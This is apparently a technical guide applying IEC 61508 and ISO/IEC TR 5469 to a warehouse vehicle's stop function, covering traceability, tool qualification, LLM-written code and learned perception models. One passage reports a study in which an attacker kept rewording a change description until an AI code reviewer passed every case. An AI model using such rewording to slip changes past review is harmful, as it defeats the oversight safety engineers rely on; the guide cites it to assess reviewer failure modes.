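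A regression test can fail because its expected result is out of date. For example, an old test may require the vehicle to keep driving with a person 2.5 m away, but after this change the vehicle should stop. When a test fails, the team has to decide whether to correct the program or the expected result, and should link every changed expected result to the change request. Otherwise a tester in a hurry could make T-5 pass by changing its expected result too.

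Rempel mentions that trace links can help a team select relevant regression tests, which saves time if the full set takes days to run. This works only if the links are complete. A team that selected tests for the speed change by following SYS-1 would have skipped T-5. The vehicle has so few tests that the team should run them all.

According to Genorma, the third edition moves traceability from the individual phases to a new Annex A table of management activities that continue throughout the lifecycle, and it adds requirements on regression testing. A team whose compliance checklist follows the 2010 phases will have to rearrange its traceability entries, though a trace table like the vehicle's already spans the phases. Regression testing may need more work if the current procedure is only to "repeat the tests", with no explanation of how the team selects them.

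### Evidence that traces help

In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed report a controlled experiment in which 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects. The participants had trace links for only half the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would affect the results less. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

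The gain in correctness matters most for safety, because changes after commissioning caused several of the incidents in the British study of control systems. However, the projects came from third parties, and engineers who wrote the code themselves might gain less from links. The experiment measured the benefit of having links but not the work of keeping them up to date, and it did not test whether traced software has fewer dangerous failures in service.

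### Recovering links with language models

A team that inherits a program without links between its requirements and code can try to recover them automatically. *R2Code* (2026) describes the task as finding which pairs belong together, out of all possible pairs of a requirement and a piece of code. Precision is the share of reported links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the method finds.

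Banerjee and colleagues tested several methods on three Java systems from tourism, healthcare and aerospace, whose true links were already known. True links are rare, with 286 among 29,606 possible pairs in iTrust, the healthcare system.

The baseline was LiSSA, a 2025 method that retrieves the 20 files most similar in wording to a requirement, then asks a language model about each one. The new methods give the model the whole program at once. In the most elaborate one, one copy of the model argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides. Under the strict instructions, the model is only asked which files are linked, while under the broad ones it is told to prefer false links to missed ones. All the results below are for the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 and are averaged over the three systems. F2 combines precision and recall, giving more weight to recall.

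| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, strict | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Whole program, strict | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Whole program, broad | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Debate, strict | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debate, broad | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

Retrieval limits what LiSSA can find. In the tourism system, a requirement about visitors' feedback had true links to six files. LiSSA found the two with similar wording and missed the four that used other terms. In the aerospace system, more than half of the true links never reached the language model because their files were not among the 20 retrieved.

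The broad instructions recover many more links but leave people with a lot of checking. For iTrust, the model given the whole program returned 2,119 links, of which 245 were correct. Those 2,119 links are only 7% of all possible pairs, so an engineer would still avoid most of the work of checking every pair by hand. The debate reduced the number of links to check by about 30% in the tourism and healthcare systems and by half in the aerospace system, where recall also fell by 19 percentage points.

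Banerjee and colleagues favour recall because a missed link takes a lot of work to find later. That makes sense for impact analysis, where a missing link can hide code that a change affects. But when a team is looking for gaps, a false link is more dangerous. If a model links SR-4 to a test that never repeats a reading, the table no longer shows that a test is missing. A model could also easily link auto_reset() to SR-6 because of the shared word. With three out of four links wrong, as in the broad debate, few gaps would be visible until someone had checked every link.

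All methods had their lowest recall on the aerospace system, whose "shall" requirements most resemble a safety specification. GPT-5 missed 30% of that system's links even when given the whole program and broad instructions. Newer models may do better. Consistent naming should also help, since giving the model the whole program worked best on well-documented code with consistent names. The Association already asks assessors to check that code uses the same terms as the design.

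## Qualifying tools, reused software and AI-written code

IEC 61508 calls the compiler, the coverage tool and the trace script off-line support tools. They never run on the vehicle, but a fault in any of them can leave it unsafe. For example, if the compiler mistranslates one comparison, the vehicle's software will contain an error that no review of the source code will find. Reused software, such as an operating system or a library, does run on the vehicle, so the team has to justify it as part of the safety function.

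### The three classes of tool

Part 4 of the standard classifies a tool by the worst thing an error in it could do.

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Examples | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable code or its data, because no output of the tool reaches them | Text editor, version control, requirements tool that generates no code | A reason for choosing the tool |
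| T2 | Hide a fault, but not create one | Coverage tool, static analyser | Also documentation of the tool's behaviour and limits, and an assessment of how it could fail and how far the team relies on it |
| T3 | Put a fault into the executable code | Compiler, code generator | Also evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation |

IEC lists the text editor under T1 although every line of source code passes through it, presumably because the programmer decides what to type and can see the result.

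The team has to consider how a coverage tool could give wrong results. For example, a tool that counts a branch as covered as soon as the program reaches the decision would report full branch coverage of the stop rule after test TTF alone. The team can check for this error by running only TTF and confirming that the tool reports the "no stop" branch as uncovered.

A team can qualify a compiler with evidence from successful use in similar projects, from validation, or from both. The 61508 Association expects validation tests to reflect how the team uses the tool, so if the program uses pointers heavily, the tests should too. The team has to qualify every new compiler version. It can rebuild an earlier release of the vehicle's software with the new version, rerun all the tests and compare the results with the old ones. It may reuse earlier evidence if the new version is unlikely to contain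 new faults, but the Association warns against assuming this for a compiler.

If an optimising compiler detects that the vehicle's state variable only ever holds three values, it may delete the branch that guards against a corrupted fourth. The Association therefore treats any change of optimisation level as a significant modification to the software.

EL-Sayed (2024) criticises two features of this scheme in *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification*, a set of slides from the testing company UL Solutions. The requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not become stricter as the SIL rises, and T1 tools need no risk analysis, even if their errors affect safety. For example, a requirements tool is T1, but it could drop SR-4, the requirement for a stuck-sensor check, when it exports the specification. The programmers would then never see the requirement, and nobody would test it.

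The same slides include a sample justification that accepts a compiler because it is "highly regarded in the industry" and because the developers have used it on many projects. An assessor cannot check much of that, so the entry would be stronger if it gave the compiler's version, the processor and settings used on those projects, and the known bugs and how the team avoids each one.

### What Annex H adds

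The third edition has a new annex on tools, Annex H, which IEC made normative in its February 2025 draft. EL-Sayed describes the November 2024 version, and the final text may differ. That version keeps three impact classes much like T1 to T3, but the evidence needed now also depends on the SIL and on how well the team could detect a tool error. Together, these factors determine a grade from 1 to 4, called TUS, for the confidence the team needs in its use of the tool.

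| Tool and SIL | Team would detect errors in the tool's own input or output (TD1) | Team would detect errors in data derived from them (TD2) | Neither (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage tool, SIL 2 | No grade | TUS 1 | TUS 1 |
| Coverage tool, SIL 3 | TUS 1 | TUS 2 | TUS 2 |
| Compiler, SIL 2 | No grade | TUS 1 | TUS 2 |
| Compiler, SIL 3 | TUS 1 | TUS 2 | TUS 3 |

Comparing the compiled machine code with the source would probably count as TD1, and testing the compiled program on the real controller as TD2. At TUS 1, the draft highly recommends only a usage plan, a classification of the tool and user documentation. TUS 2 adds version control, a usage history, a process for handling reported problems and an assessment of the tool in the team's own setting. At TUS 3, the draft also highly recommends evidence of how the maker specified and verified the tool, but it only recommends a usage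 history. A SIL 3 team with no way to detect compiler errors would therefore need the maker's cooperation, whereas thorough tests on the controller would lower the requirement to TUS 2.

### Three routes for reused software

A team that wants to put an existing operating system or library into the vehicle can justify it in one of three ways. All three require a safety manual for the software.

**Route 1S** is for software that its supplier developed to IEC 61508. The team mostly has to check that the certificate covers how it will use the software, including the exact version, processor and build tools. For instance, a certificate for an operating system may exclude the network software that comes with it.

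**Route 2S** relies on a record of use. The 61508 Association expects auditable numbers of copies in service, a fault history that allows for unreported faults, and conditions of use similar to the new ones. Bulk licence sales do not count, because nobody knows whether the buyers ran the software. EL-Sayed calculates that SIL 1 requires 3 million hours without failure for 95% confidence, or 4.6 million for 99%, and that SIL 2 requires ten times as many. A fleet of a hundred vehicles would need sixty years to accumulate the 30 million hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence. His figures are for the strict end of each SIL band. At the lenient end of SIL 2, the fleet would still need six years, and a single failure or substantial software update in that time could undermine the argument.

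**Route 3S** is an assessment of existing software that was not developed in compliance with the standard and has too few operating hours. The team writes the specification the software should have had for its new use, reviews and tests all parts of the code, and analyses how it could fail. It also has to remove or isolate functions the vehicle does not need, or show by extensive testing that they do not interfere. This may take a few weeks for a small sensor driver, but for a large operating system it can take more work than writing a smaller replacement.

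In 2016, IEC supplemented these rules with a technical specification on reused software, IEC TS 61508-3-1. According to Genorma, the third edition moves the specification's requirements into clause 7 and extends them to cover systematic capability SC 3 and SC 4. If the vehicle's function rises to SIL 3, the team can find the requirements for reused software at that level in Part 3 itself.

### A qualified Rust compiler

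Ferrocene, a version of the compiler for the programming language Rust, involves both sets of rules. Its maker, Ferrous Systems, obtained the first qualification of a Rust compiler from the German certification body TÜV SÜD, and the compiler is now qualified for use up to SIL 3. That qualification does not cover the code that a Rust program normally includes from the language's core library, because that code ends up inside the vehicle. In December 2025 Ferrous Systems (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had certified a subset of the core library to SIL 2.

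If the vehicle's team writes next_state() in Rust at SIL 2, it can use the compiler and the certified subset of the library, which includes Option, a type that can represent a missing sensor reading. A checking tool flags calls to functions outside the subset. The team should not rely on Cargo, Rust's usual build program, because Ferrous Systems has not qualified it. Cargo connects to the internet, which makes it hard to qualify. The team can call the compiler directly from a short script instead.

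At SIL 3 the compiler would still be suitable, but the library subset would not be enough, so the team would have to write its own replacements or arrange a further assessment. eeNews Europe reports that release 26.02.0 certified more of the library but also includes changes from two newer versions of Rust. A team that updates to get one more library function therefore also gets a new compiler and has to do the work that a new compiler requires.

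In *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (2026), a firmware engineer who works on SIL 2 mobile robots told the Rust Blog that the compiler does 90% of what his team's stack-analysis tools used to check in C. This is one person's estimate, but it illustrates a sensible trade in which a team can put more effort into one T3 tool, the compiler, and rely less on several T2 tools.

Linux has been harder to qualify. OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, planned to have a Linux platform certified to SIL 2 by mid-2014. Route 1S is excluded because the Linux kernel wasn't developed to IEC 61508. The kernel has been used very widely, but it changes so fast that its hours of use are spread across many versions. Ahmann (2025), in a presentation on Linux in safety systems, lists Route 3S among the certification pathways. *Linux for Safe Applications*, by Elektrobit's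 development partner emlix, reports that Elektrobit, a supplier to carmakers, presented a Linux-based system in April 2024 that TÜV Nord had assessed as suitable up to SIL 2.

### Code from a language model: tool or author?

If a language model writes next_state(), Part 3 can be read in two ways. The model may count as a T3 tool, which the team has to qualify, because its output contributes to the executable code. Or it may be treated like a programmer, in which case the team reviews, tests and traces its code instead of qualifying the model as a tool.

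A language model fits the literal definition of a T3 tool. The argument for treating it as an author instead is that people can read and correct the source code it writes before anything runs. MISRA, which publishes widely used rules for safe C, makes a similar distinction. A director at the toolmaker Perforce told eeNews Europe that the 2025 rules moved guidance on generated code into a separate document, for code "never read or modified by a human". MISRA (2025) published an introduction to those guidelines in January 2025.

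Assessment bodies and regulators do not seem to have published a position on whether a model that writes code counts as a tool or an author under Part 3. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, has usage levels B1 and B2 for AI used in developing a safety system, but these do not settle the question. The team should agree its approach with the assessor during safety planning.

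#### Repeatability

A compiler given the same source, version and settings should produce the same program again. A language model often gives different answers to the same request, and a supplier may replace or withdraw a hosted model. This makes it hard to treat the model as a tool, because the Association requires that the team can reconstruct any baseline. Running a fixed copy of the model with no randomness would solve that problem. The bigger problem is that no document defines the correct output for every request to a language model, whereas testers can check a C compiler's translation against the language standard, which defines what each program means.

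If the model is treated as an author, repeatability hardly matters, because the team stores the code as it would a human programmer's and never needs to generate it again. The team does need to know whether this particular program is correct, and results vary widely. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave one specification to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random acceptance tests. When the researchers ran those 48 on a million further inputs, 27 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. A program that fails on about 1% of inputs, as that one did, has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

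#### Shared errors

A team may ask the same model for both the code and its tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty Python programs written by five models and had each model write tests in two ways. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty code, detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, detected 25%. Average line coverage was between 95% and 99% either way, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference.

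Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap. Showing a model both the description and the code was barely better than showing it the code alone. The study used short programming tasks and mostly small models, and it left out easy-to-detect faults, so the percentages will not apply to a vehicle controller. But the direction was the same for all five models and agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for tests written from buggy Java code.

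A model that writes tests from the requirements should therefore do so in a session with no access to the code. Even then the tests missed three quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that giving models a written specification improved the expected results they wrote for tests, but a person still had to check them.

Using a different model for the tests may help less than it seems. Ron and colleagues used AI-written programs to repeat a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 human programmers working separately made many of the same mistakes. Two or more of the AI-written programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

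Most of the faulty programs shared one geometrical mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, thin triangle is much larger than the smallest circle containing them. They therefore wrongly reported that some sets of points did not fit.

Ron and colleagues still recommend running three AI-written programs and taking a majority vote, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the single-program failures came from the worst program, which two better programs will usually outvote. Voting did not help when two of the three programs shared the geometrical mistake. A vehicle team could not use these results to argue that two SC 2 programs are independent enough for SC 3.

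Human teams share errors too, so this evidence does not rule out treating the model as an author. It does mean the team should treat code and tests from one model as one person's work, and probably be cautious about treating two models as two independent people.

#### Reviewers' capacity

Qualification justifies using a compiler's output without reading it line by line. A team that treats the model as an author still has to read its code. The Association expects a complete review of the code against the design, ranging from a check by one colleague to a formal inspection, depending on the integrity required. If a careful reviewer covers 150 lines an hour and the stop software has 3,000 lines, a full review takes 20 hours. A model can rewrite all of those lines in minutes, and if it does so for five changes in a month, the reviewer has 100 hours of work. The team can keep this manageable by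 allowing the model to change only the functions that the impact analysis identifies.

Automatic checks can do some of the reviewers' work. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used a static analyser to check AI-written C++ against MISRA's rules, and none of the four assistants it tested produced compliant code by default. Those models are now out of date, and an analyser finds such violations with little effort anyway.

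In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built a coding assistant for safety-critical car software with separate commands to generate, edit and verify code. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and the car-parts maker AUMOVIO, which have an interest in the assistant's success. In a two-week pilot, nine AUMOVIO developers used the "verify" command the most, including on code they had written themselves. They could run it at any time and didn't have to rely on the model to decide that its own code needed checking.

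The researchers also scored the assistant on 822 functions held back from production code. On the C functions, the best set-up of their main model averaged 1.22 violations of coding rules and 0.54 of architecture rules per function. The AI-written C scored better than the engineers' code, but Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to the kind of code the checkers score well and do not claim that the AI-written code was better. The checkers look for patterns in the text, so they could detect a missing pointer check in the vehicle's code but not misplaced brackets in the stop rule.

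A second AI model could review the code for meaning, but if the team relies on it to find faults, it is at least a T2 tool, and the team has to assess how it can fail. For example, the way someone describes a change can sway the model's review. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which an attacker who kept rewording the description got past the automated review in every case. Where the team has machine-checked proofs, reviewers can concentrate on the specification.

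#### How Annex H would treat the model

Under the draft Annex H, whether the model is treated as a tool or as an author matters less than how thoroughly the team checks its code. If engineers review every function against the design and test it against the requirements, they can argue for TD1 on the grounds that they would detect the model's errors in its direct output. The model then needs no grade at SIL 2 and only TUS 1 at SIL 3, so treating it as a tool adds little to the checks that human-written code already needs.

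If the only check is a set of tests that the same model wrote after the code, a cautious assessor would choose TD3. The requirement rises to TUS 2 at SIL 2 and TUS 3 at SIL 3, where the draft highly recommends evidence of how the maker specified and verified the tool. The supplier of a general-purpose language model is unlikely to have that evidence in a form an assessor would accept.

For the vehicle at SIL 2, the safety plan could contain this entry: "A language model may draft code for the stop software. We store the code, the request and the model's version. The engineer who made the request counts as the author, and a different engineer reviews every changed function against the design. Tests come from the requirements, and a person confirms each expected result before the tests run. No change may exceed 200 lines."

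## Deciding which parts of the standard apply to a learned model

People can read and correct source code, even when a language model drafts it. A learned model is harder to fit into Part 3 because nobody writes its rules. Suppose the vehicle's manufacturer adds a camera and a neural network that detects people in the images. The network combines the brightness values in each image with millions of stored numbers, called weights, to produce a result such as "person at 1.8 m". The weights come from training, in which a program adjusts them until the network's results mostly match the labels on a large set of images. The trained network then supplies "near" in the stop rule.

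### The row on AI in Table A.2

Annex A of the 2010 edition of Part 3 rates AI in only one row, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in Table A.2 on software architecture. The row has a dash at SIL 1 and NR at SIL 2, 3 and 4, the same ratings as dynamic reconfiguration in the row below.

Read broadly, this row advises against any learned model from SIL 2 upwards. Read narrowly, it covers only software that uses AI to correct faults or reorganise itself while the system is running. The wording favours the narrow reading, as does Part 7, which describes the technique as using AI to forecast and correct faults in operation. A person detector whose weights stay fixed after release does none of these things. If each vehicle kept adjusting its detector's weights using camera recordings from the warehouse, that would be dynamic reconfiguration, and the NR in the next row would apply.

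The narrow reading gives the team only limited help, because the rest of Part 3 still applies. An assessor can ask which coding standard the weights follow, and there is no sensible answer. The broad reading doesn't prohibit the network, because NR means "not recommended". Under either reading, a SIL 2 team has to justify the network to its assessor.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC published more detailed guidance in 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has the same text. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements for a product to meet. One of the two scales in its classification scheme, the usage level, describes how directly the AI affects a safety function.

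| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network supplies "near" to the stop rule |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make automated decisions | A network checks the brake current for signs of wear and alerts a technician |
| B1, B2 | Used only in development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decision-making in the function developed | A language model drafts next_state() |
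| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network plans routes away from people, so the stop function acts less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A network on a separate computer counts pallets |

The AI technology class describes how far existing safety standards can deal with the component. In Class I, the existing standards are sufficient, as they would be for a formula with three weights that an engineer chose and can explain. In Class II, they are not sufficient, but the team can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, no such methods are known.

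Combining the two scales gives this result:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus an "appropriate set of requirements" | No known solution |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

From A1 to C, the table covers only models that finish learning during development. At D, a model may continue to learn in service.

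The table doesn't include SILs, and its Class II entry is worded the same for a network that controls the brake and one that plans routes. The team has to work out which requirements are appropriate at its own level and SIL, and then persuade an assessor.

The boundary between Class II and Class III is also imprecise. One of the worked examples in TR 5469 is a warehouse robot much like this vehicle. Cameras feed a network that estimates distances, and ordinary code uses the result to decide whether to trigger a protective stop. TR 5469 lists six properties the network needs, such as robustness and verifiability, and shows the analysis for verifiability. The criteria include "pixel level KPIs" (performance measures for each pixel), test plans and statistical analysis, but no target values. TR 5469 concludes that suitable kinds of method exist for every property, so the network is Class II.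 A network can be placed in this class before those methods have shown it to be good enough for SIL 2.

### Classifying the vehicle twice

In the robot example, ISO and IEC class the network as A1 even though ordinary code issues the stop command. The same applies to the vehicle, because if the network fails to detect somebody, "near" is false and correct code will let the vehicle drive on.

The classification changes if the manufacturer instead keeps the laser sensor and the conventional stop function and uses the network only to choose routes and speeds.

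| | Network supplies "near" | Laser supplies "near", network chooses route and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Usage level | A1 | C, or D with strict separation |
| Technology class | II at best | II at best, but irrelevant at D |
| Elements that must support SIL 2 | Camera, network, controller, brake | Laser, controller, brake |
| If the network misses a person | The vehicle may hit them | The vehicle brakes at 2 m |
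| Learning in service | No | Only at D |

The classification in the right-hand column depends on what the network can do. If it can choose any speed up to 2.5 m/s, the 2 m limit is too short at the top speed, so the manufacturer needs a separate limiter that caps the vehicle at 2 m/s whatever speed the network requests. The network must also be unable to mute the laser, for example by classifying an obstacle as a pallet. If it can cancel a stop, it is part of the safety function and the level is A1 again.

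Even with those protections, level C fits better than D if the network is meant to keep the vehicle away from people. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Suppose the laser stop acts twenty times a shift without the network and twice with it. If the network fails, the rate returns to twenty, which is acceptable as long as the team designed and assessed the stop function for that rate.

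#### A hydrogen system classed at level D

The definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation, as a recent example shows. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed space, one AI model estimates the leak rate from sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see a map of predicted concentrations with confidence bounds. A separate emergency shutdown, built with conventional logic, acts automatically when hydrogen reaches about 4% in air, the lowest concentration at which it can burn.

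Flehmig and colleagues class the AI at level D because it is independent of the shutdown. However, its purpose is to let operators act early and avoid the shutdown. This would lower the demand rate on a safety system, which TR 5469 gives as an example of level C. At level C, unlike level D, the models would not be allowed to keep learning in service.

The automatic shutdown still works if the forecast is wrong, so its independence protects against the worst outcome. But operators can also trigger a shutdown by hand, and a reassuring forecast might lead them to wait. The AI and the automatic shutdown also use the same sensors in this design, so a sensor that reads too low could mislead the operators and delay the automatic shutdown at the same time.

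### Separating the model from the software that runs it

A neural network on a vehicle comes with a lot of ordinary software. TR 5469 separates elements that do not depend on the use case, such as a matrix multiplication library, from those that do, mainly the trained model. Part 3 applies to the libraries in the usual way.

| Element | Example | How Part 3 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | CUDA C++, for Nvidia's graphics processors | As for other software |
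| Inference engine, which runs the trained network | TensorRT | As for other software |
| Compiler | gcc | As a support tool |
| Training framework | TensorFlow, PyTorch | As a support tool, but hard to qualify |
| Trained model | The network's structure and weights | Only in part |

The separation is useful because many faults have nothing to do with learning. For example, if the inference engine swaps red and blue in an image, the network might miss people in orange safety vests, although it detected them in the laboratory. Reviewers and testers can find this mistake with the usual methods, and adding training data is not a good substitute for correcting it.

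ISO and IEC describe TensorRT as certified, but the team still has to check what the certificate covers. The training framework never runs on the vehicle, but it produces the weights, so it probably counts as a T3 tool under Part 4's definition. Frameworks such as TensorFlow are general commercial or open-source products that change often, and their makers did not develop them to IEC 61508.

Clause 7 has no separate phase for collecting and labelling images. TR 5469 maps this work to software design and development, the phase when programmers would otherwise write the code. If a team follows that mapping, its verification plan should cover the images and labels as well as the source code.

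### What Annex A of TR 5469 concludes

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables in Part 3 row by row and comments on whether each technique works for AI. The comments fall into six groups:

| Outcome | Techniques | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | Black-box testing, error-detecting codes, guaranteed cycle time, configuration management, most traceability | Usually only "applicable … as well" |
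| Applies with a new meaning | Fault detection, graceful degradation, module size limits | Detect inputs unlike the training data; respond to lower certainty; count nodes or layers instead of lines |
| Applies to the libraries, but is difficult for the model | Language subset, coding standards, much static analysis, structural coverage | A network has few branches or statements to examine |
| Possible in part | Formal proof, a full safety specification | Hardly possible for a whole AI application |
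| Not appropriate | Stateless design | No reason given |
| Under review | AI fault correction, dynamic reconfiguration | Left to future editions of Part 3 |

Most rows belong to the first group, but they are hard to use in practice. For example, the annex rates fault tree analysis as applicable. A fault tree for the vehicle can contain a box called "network misses person", but the annex does not explain how to break that box down into causes or assign it a probability. The annex also leaves out the recommendation letters, so a team cannot tell whether a technique that works poorly on a model should count for more or less at SIL 3 than at SIL 2.

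The annex is inconsistent about its scope. According to its introduction, it covers Class I elements, while Annex B deals with Class II. But many of its comments discuss deep neural networks, which ISO and IEC place in Class II or III elsewhere in the document. A team should therefore not cite the annex as evidence that Part 3's techniques are sufficient for its network. The annex is more useful as a list of gaps. Wherever a comment describes a technique as "very difficult" for models, the team needs another method with the same purpose.

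The verdict on stateless design is hard to defend. Software is stateless if each result depends only on the current input. A feed-forward network, the usual kind for detecting people in single images, calculates its result from one image and keeps nothing for the next, so it meets the definition better than most ordinary programs do. ISO and IEC may have been thinking of networks that track people from image to image, which do keep a state.

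The distinction affects the vehicle's design. With a stateless network, testers can replay any image and get the same result, and a corrupted image cannot affect later results. But if somebody bends down and the network misses them in a single image, "near" becomes false and the state machine goes from Person stop to Driving. To prevent this, the team could require two seconds of images in which the network detects nobody nearby before the vehicle restarts. That timer belongs in ordinary code, where the team can prove or test it fully.

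### Supervisors, monitors and fallbacks

ISO and IEC prefer using an architecture that tolerates the model's failures over relying only on improving the model. They describe three kinds of such architecture, which a designer can combine.

#### Detecting trouble and falling back

A monitor checks for signs that the network may be wrong and switches to a simpler, safe action. The vehicle has an easy fallback in braking, but detecting the trouble is harder. The monitor can check the input, for example whether the image is much darker than any in the training data. But simple brightness limits will miss most gaps in that data. An image of a person carrying a large mirror, for instance, may be normal in every measurable respect. The monitor can also use the network's own confidence, but TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong results with high confidence.

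The monitor's own delay also adds to the stopping distance. At 2 m/s the vehicle stops only just within the 2 m limit. If the monitor needs another 0.2 seconds to recognise a problem, the stopping distance rises to 2.33 m, and the vehicle can't stop in time for a person 2 m away. The team would have to lower the top speed or detect people further away.

A human can act as the supervisor in some systems, but a person has about a third of a second to react when the vehicle is at full speed. People can also make matters worse by intervening. In ISO and IEC's example, a driver unaware of black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully.

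#### Limiting what the model can do

A supervisor can also set limits within which the model is free to choose. On the vehicle, conventional code could take the clear distance from the laser and calculate the highest speed from which the vehicle can still stop:

0.3v + v²/3 ≤ clear distance

This permits speeds of about 2.5 m/s with 3 m clear, 2 m/s with 2 m and 1.3 m/s with 1 m. The network can request any speed, and the supervisor reduces it to the limit. The limit must depend on the clear distance, because a vehicle cannot change speed instantly and the supervisor has to act while there is still room to brake.

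If the supervisor's limits are so tight that the vehicle can do only what the conventional controller would have done, the network adds cost without changing how the vehicle behaves.

A supervisor also protects only against dangers that it can detect. The laser beam passes over a person lying on the floor. If the manufacturer added the camera for that case, the laser cannot check the network's result, and the network is at A1 for this hazard, however good the supervisor is. Flehmig and colleagues likewise write that where the AI interprets images, a conventional safety function may be unable to process the same input reliably.

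The team can still assess the two hazards separately. People seldom lie in front of the vehicle, so the risk assessment might require only SIL 1 for people lying down and SIL 2 for people standing up. The AI row in Table A.2 has a dash at SIL 1, so even on the broad reading the standard does not advise against the network.

#### Using several diverse models

The third architecture has two or more models that check each other. Suppose two networks each miss one person in 1,000, and the vehicle brakes if either detects somebody. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss one person in a million. If the second network also misses a tenth of the people the first one misses, both miss one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

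TR 5469 suggests making models diverse by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Different sensors probably help the most, because a laser supplies its own light and can work in the dark, where two camera networks would both perform poorly. ISO and IEC don't specify how to measure diversity, but they expect a team that relies on it to show that the models have no common causes of failure. They also allow one AI model to monitor another if the team justifies that the two are independent enough.

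### Why railways keep AI out of high-SIL functions

The railway industry has so far avoided this problem by using AI only where safety does not depend on it, for example to predict when track equipment will need maintenance. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, who all work for the train maker Alstom, report this in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that developers typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy in AI models, which is too low to meet the hazard rates that SILs require. On the Copenhagen metro, door control is SIL 3, and functions such as interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, are SIL 4.

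Accuracy per image must be converted to a failure rate per hour before it can be compared with the standard's limits. Suppose the warehouse vehicle meets ten people an hour and its network detects 99% of them. It misses one person every ten hours on average. If every miss is dangerous, that is 0.1 failures per hour, or 100,000 times the upper limit for SIL 2. To meet the limit, the network could miss at most one person in ten million.

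The network gets several images of each person, which helps if its errors are independent. With 99% accuracy per image, the chance of missing somebody in five consecutive images would then be one in ten billion. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misses a person in one will often miss them in the next. The real chance lies somewhere between one in ten billion and one in a hundred, and only measurements on sequences of images can narrow it down.

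Besides the objection about accuracy, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues argue that even good models can fail on inputs unlike their training data, and that current standards do not fully address AI, which makes compliance hard to assess. They also doubt the usual tools for explaining a network's result, because these only approximate how the network reached it. For now, they consider simple models such as linear regression and decision trees the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation. Such models could qualify as Class I because engineers can read them in full, but nobody has a decision tree that reliably recognises people in camera images.

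### TS 22440 and the third edition

TR 5469 is a stopgap while ISO and IEC write TS 22440, a multi-part technical specification titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 will contain requirements. According to the project entry for the German version, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, developers should use Part 1 with the functional safety standards that apply to their product. BSI describes the series as covering all AI technologies, with specific detail on machine learning.

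Part 3 of the specification, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part by the start of December.

The third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this specification. IEC (2025) adopts the three classes in the foreword to its draft of Part 1, under the name "software technology class". The draft applies the standard directly to Class I software, and to Class II software together with the additional requirements in TS 22440. It gives no way to apply the standard to Class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

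The draft of Part 3 differs slightly from Part 1 in that its scope lists all three classes without Part 1's condition for Class II. A note refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440. IEC states in the foreword that Part 3's treatment of AI is limited to such references, so the new edition will not supply the missing techniques for learned models. Despite its title, a new annex called "Data driven systems" has headings about systems that users configure with parameters, not models trained on data. The final text may differ from these drafts.

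If the third edition appears early in 2027 and TS 22440 does not, a team with a Class II network will have a standard that depends on an unpublished document. The team could agree with its assessor to use TR 5469 in the meantime, record the usage level and class with the reasons for each, and plan to repeat the classification when the specification comes out. The delay matters much less for a vehicle with an independent conventional stop function, because the safety case for that function does not depend on the network.

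## Specifying a learned model and proving properties of it

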